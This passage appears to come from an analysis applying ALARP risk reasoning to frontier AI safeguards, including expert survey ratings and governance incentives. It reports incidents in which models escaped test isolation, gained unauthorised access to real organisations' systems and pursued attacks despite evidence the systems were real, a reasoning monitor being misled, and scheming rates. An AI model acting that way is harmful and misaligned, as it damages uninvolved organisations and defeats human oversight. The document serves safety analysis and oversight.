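In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came close to producing a list of controls rated for effectiveness and feasibility. They invited 303 experts to assess 27 measures, and 76 completed the survey. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and discrimination. They could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible.

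| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, across the four risks | Experts who considered it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% | 98% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 99% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 98% |
| Intolerable-risk limits set by a third party | 51–78% | 97% |

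At least 91% of the experts considered each measure feasible. Identity checks on users had the highest share of experts calling them infeasible, at 9%, while 7% said the same about sharing safety cases.

The percentages show how many experts agreed that a measure would help, not how much it would help. A measure with 91% agreement might still remove only a twentieth of the risk. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them, which excludes most of the ways in which controls fail. The feasibility rating covered only whether the science and technology were mature enough, so a measure could score 99% and still be unaffordable. Only 8% of the respondents worked in industry, where people are most likely to know the practical difficulties.

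Several of the top measures prevent accidents only indirectly. An audit or an incident report can reveal a missing safeguard, but somebody must then install it. In an ALARP argument, these measures mainly support the search for hazards and controls (premises 1 and 4) and later reviews (premise 7). A developer who listed them in a table with filters, and assigned each entry its own share of the risk reduction, would probably count the same reduction twice.

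There is now one good example of incident reporting at work. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later and found three incidents within a day.

### Isolation that existed only on paper

Developers test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a fictional company's computers. To see what the model can do, they switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In all four, the models gained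 unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Isolation was completely ineffective in these tests, though it would have looked almost perfect on a list of controls. The earliest incident was in January, so the failure went unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. An ALARP argument could hardly have justified leaving out checks that take so little effort.

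The misunderstanding also weakened a second control, the model's own restraint, because a model told it is in a simulation has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was a serious problem too. The models had tended to ignore evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited one model's record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

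Isolation can also fail when it is correctly installed. OpenAI's models escaped in July by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. A test environment has to withstand the hacking skill of the model inside it, so its success in containing an older model is weak evidence that it will contain a more capable one. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training and uses its strongest models to test the containment continually. This resembles testing a shutdown valve every month, except that the containment has to become stronger as the models become more capable.

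### How well safeguards have worked in tests

Anthropic also checked whether other controls would have caught the three main incidents. The classifiers that block hacking in one of its released models would have stopped all three, and those that block dangerous autonomous actions would have stopped two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the most serious incident. The model had acted on the mistaken belief that its environment was simulated, and its reasoning led the monitors to the same conclusion.

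These results are more useful than a survey because they show how particular controls performed on real failures. But three incidents is a very small sample. A classifier that misses 6 attacks in 10 would still catch three in a row about 6% of the time.

Training has also reduced harmful behaviour. In a simulated replica of one test, the model responsible for the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

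Feakins and colleagues cite a larger effect. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming is when a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. To enter 90% in the effectiveness column, a developer would have to show that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect it is being tested.

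### Who pays and who is exposed

In *Edwards*, the Coal Board would have paid to secure the roadway, while the miners bore the risk of a collapse. AI developers similarly bear the burden of safeguards, in computing costs, delays and lost customers, but much of the risk falls on outsiders. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it reported in July, and neither had noticed the intrusion or agreed to the risk.

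A developer that voluntarily applies ALARP has a conflict of interest, because it estimates the risk, values its own sacrifice and decides whether that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. British law deals with this conflict by requiring a duty holder that refuses a safety measure to justify the refusal to an inspector and, if necessary, a court. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than developers to set risk limits. They also warn that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and suggest asking separate assessors to judge each step towards a harm.

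Competition makes self-assessment harder. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It promised to keep its own safeguards more protective. Such a clause has some logic, because a safeguard prevents less harm if attackers can use another company's model.

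Suppose a developer may refuse a safeguard only if it costs more than 10 times the value of the harm it would prevent. A safeguard that costs £20 million and would prevent £10 million of harm has a ratio of 2, so the developer must adopt it. If a rival's unprotected model is available, the safeguard might prevent only £1 million of harm. The ratio then rises to 20, and the developer may refuse. The rival can make the same calculation, so each company can justify omitting the safeguard because the other has omitted it. Koessler and colleagues warn of this kind of reasoning. A regulator could prevent it by assessing the companies together and requiring the same safeguard from both.

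OpenAI has since called for common rules that would require developers to show that safeguards are adequate before passing agreed capability limits. It said that its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). An ALARP argument may count lost profit as part of the sacrifice, but OpenAI's directors are under a stricter obligation. The *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns on the company's governance, explains that agreements with two state attorneys general require the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so directors could still argue that an early release does more good than harm.

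Outside scrutiny of AI companies' safety practices is growing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from other high-risk industries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These reviews compare companies but do not measure how much risk a particular safeguard removes.

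Assessors with inside access can get closer to that. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They could check, for example, whether a test environment is isolated. But if a developer wrongly refuses an affordable control, somebody also needs the power to stop the training run or release, as HSE can stop dangerous work on an offshore platform.
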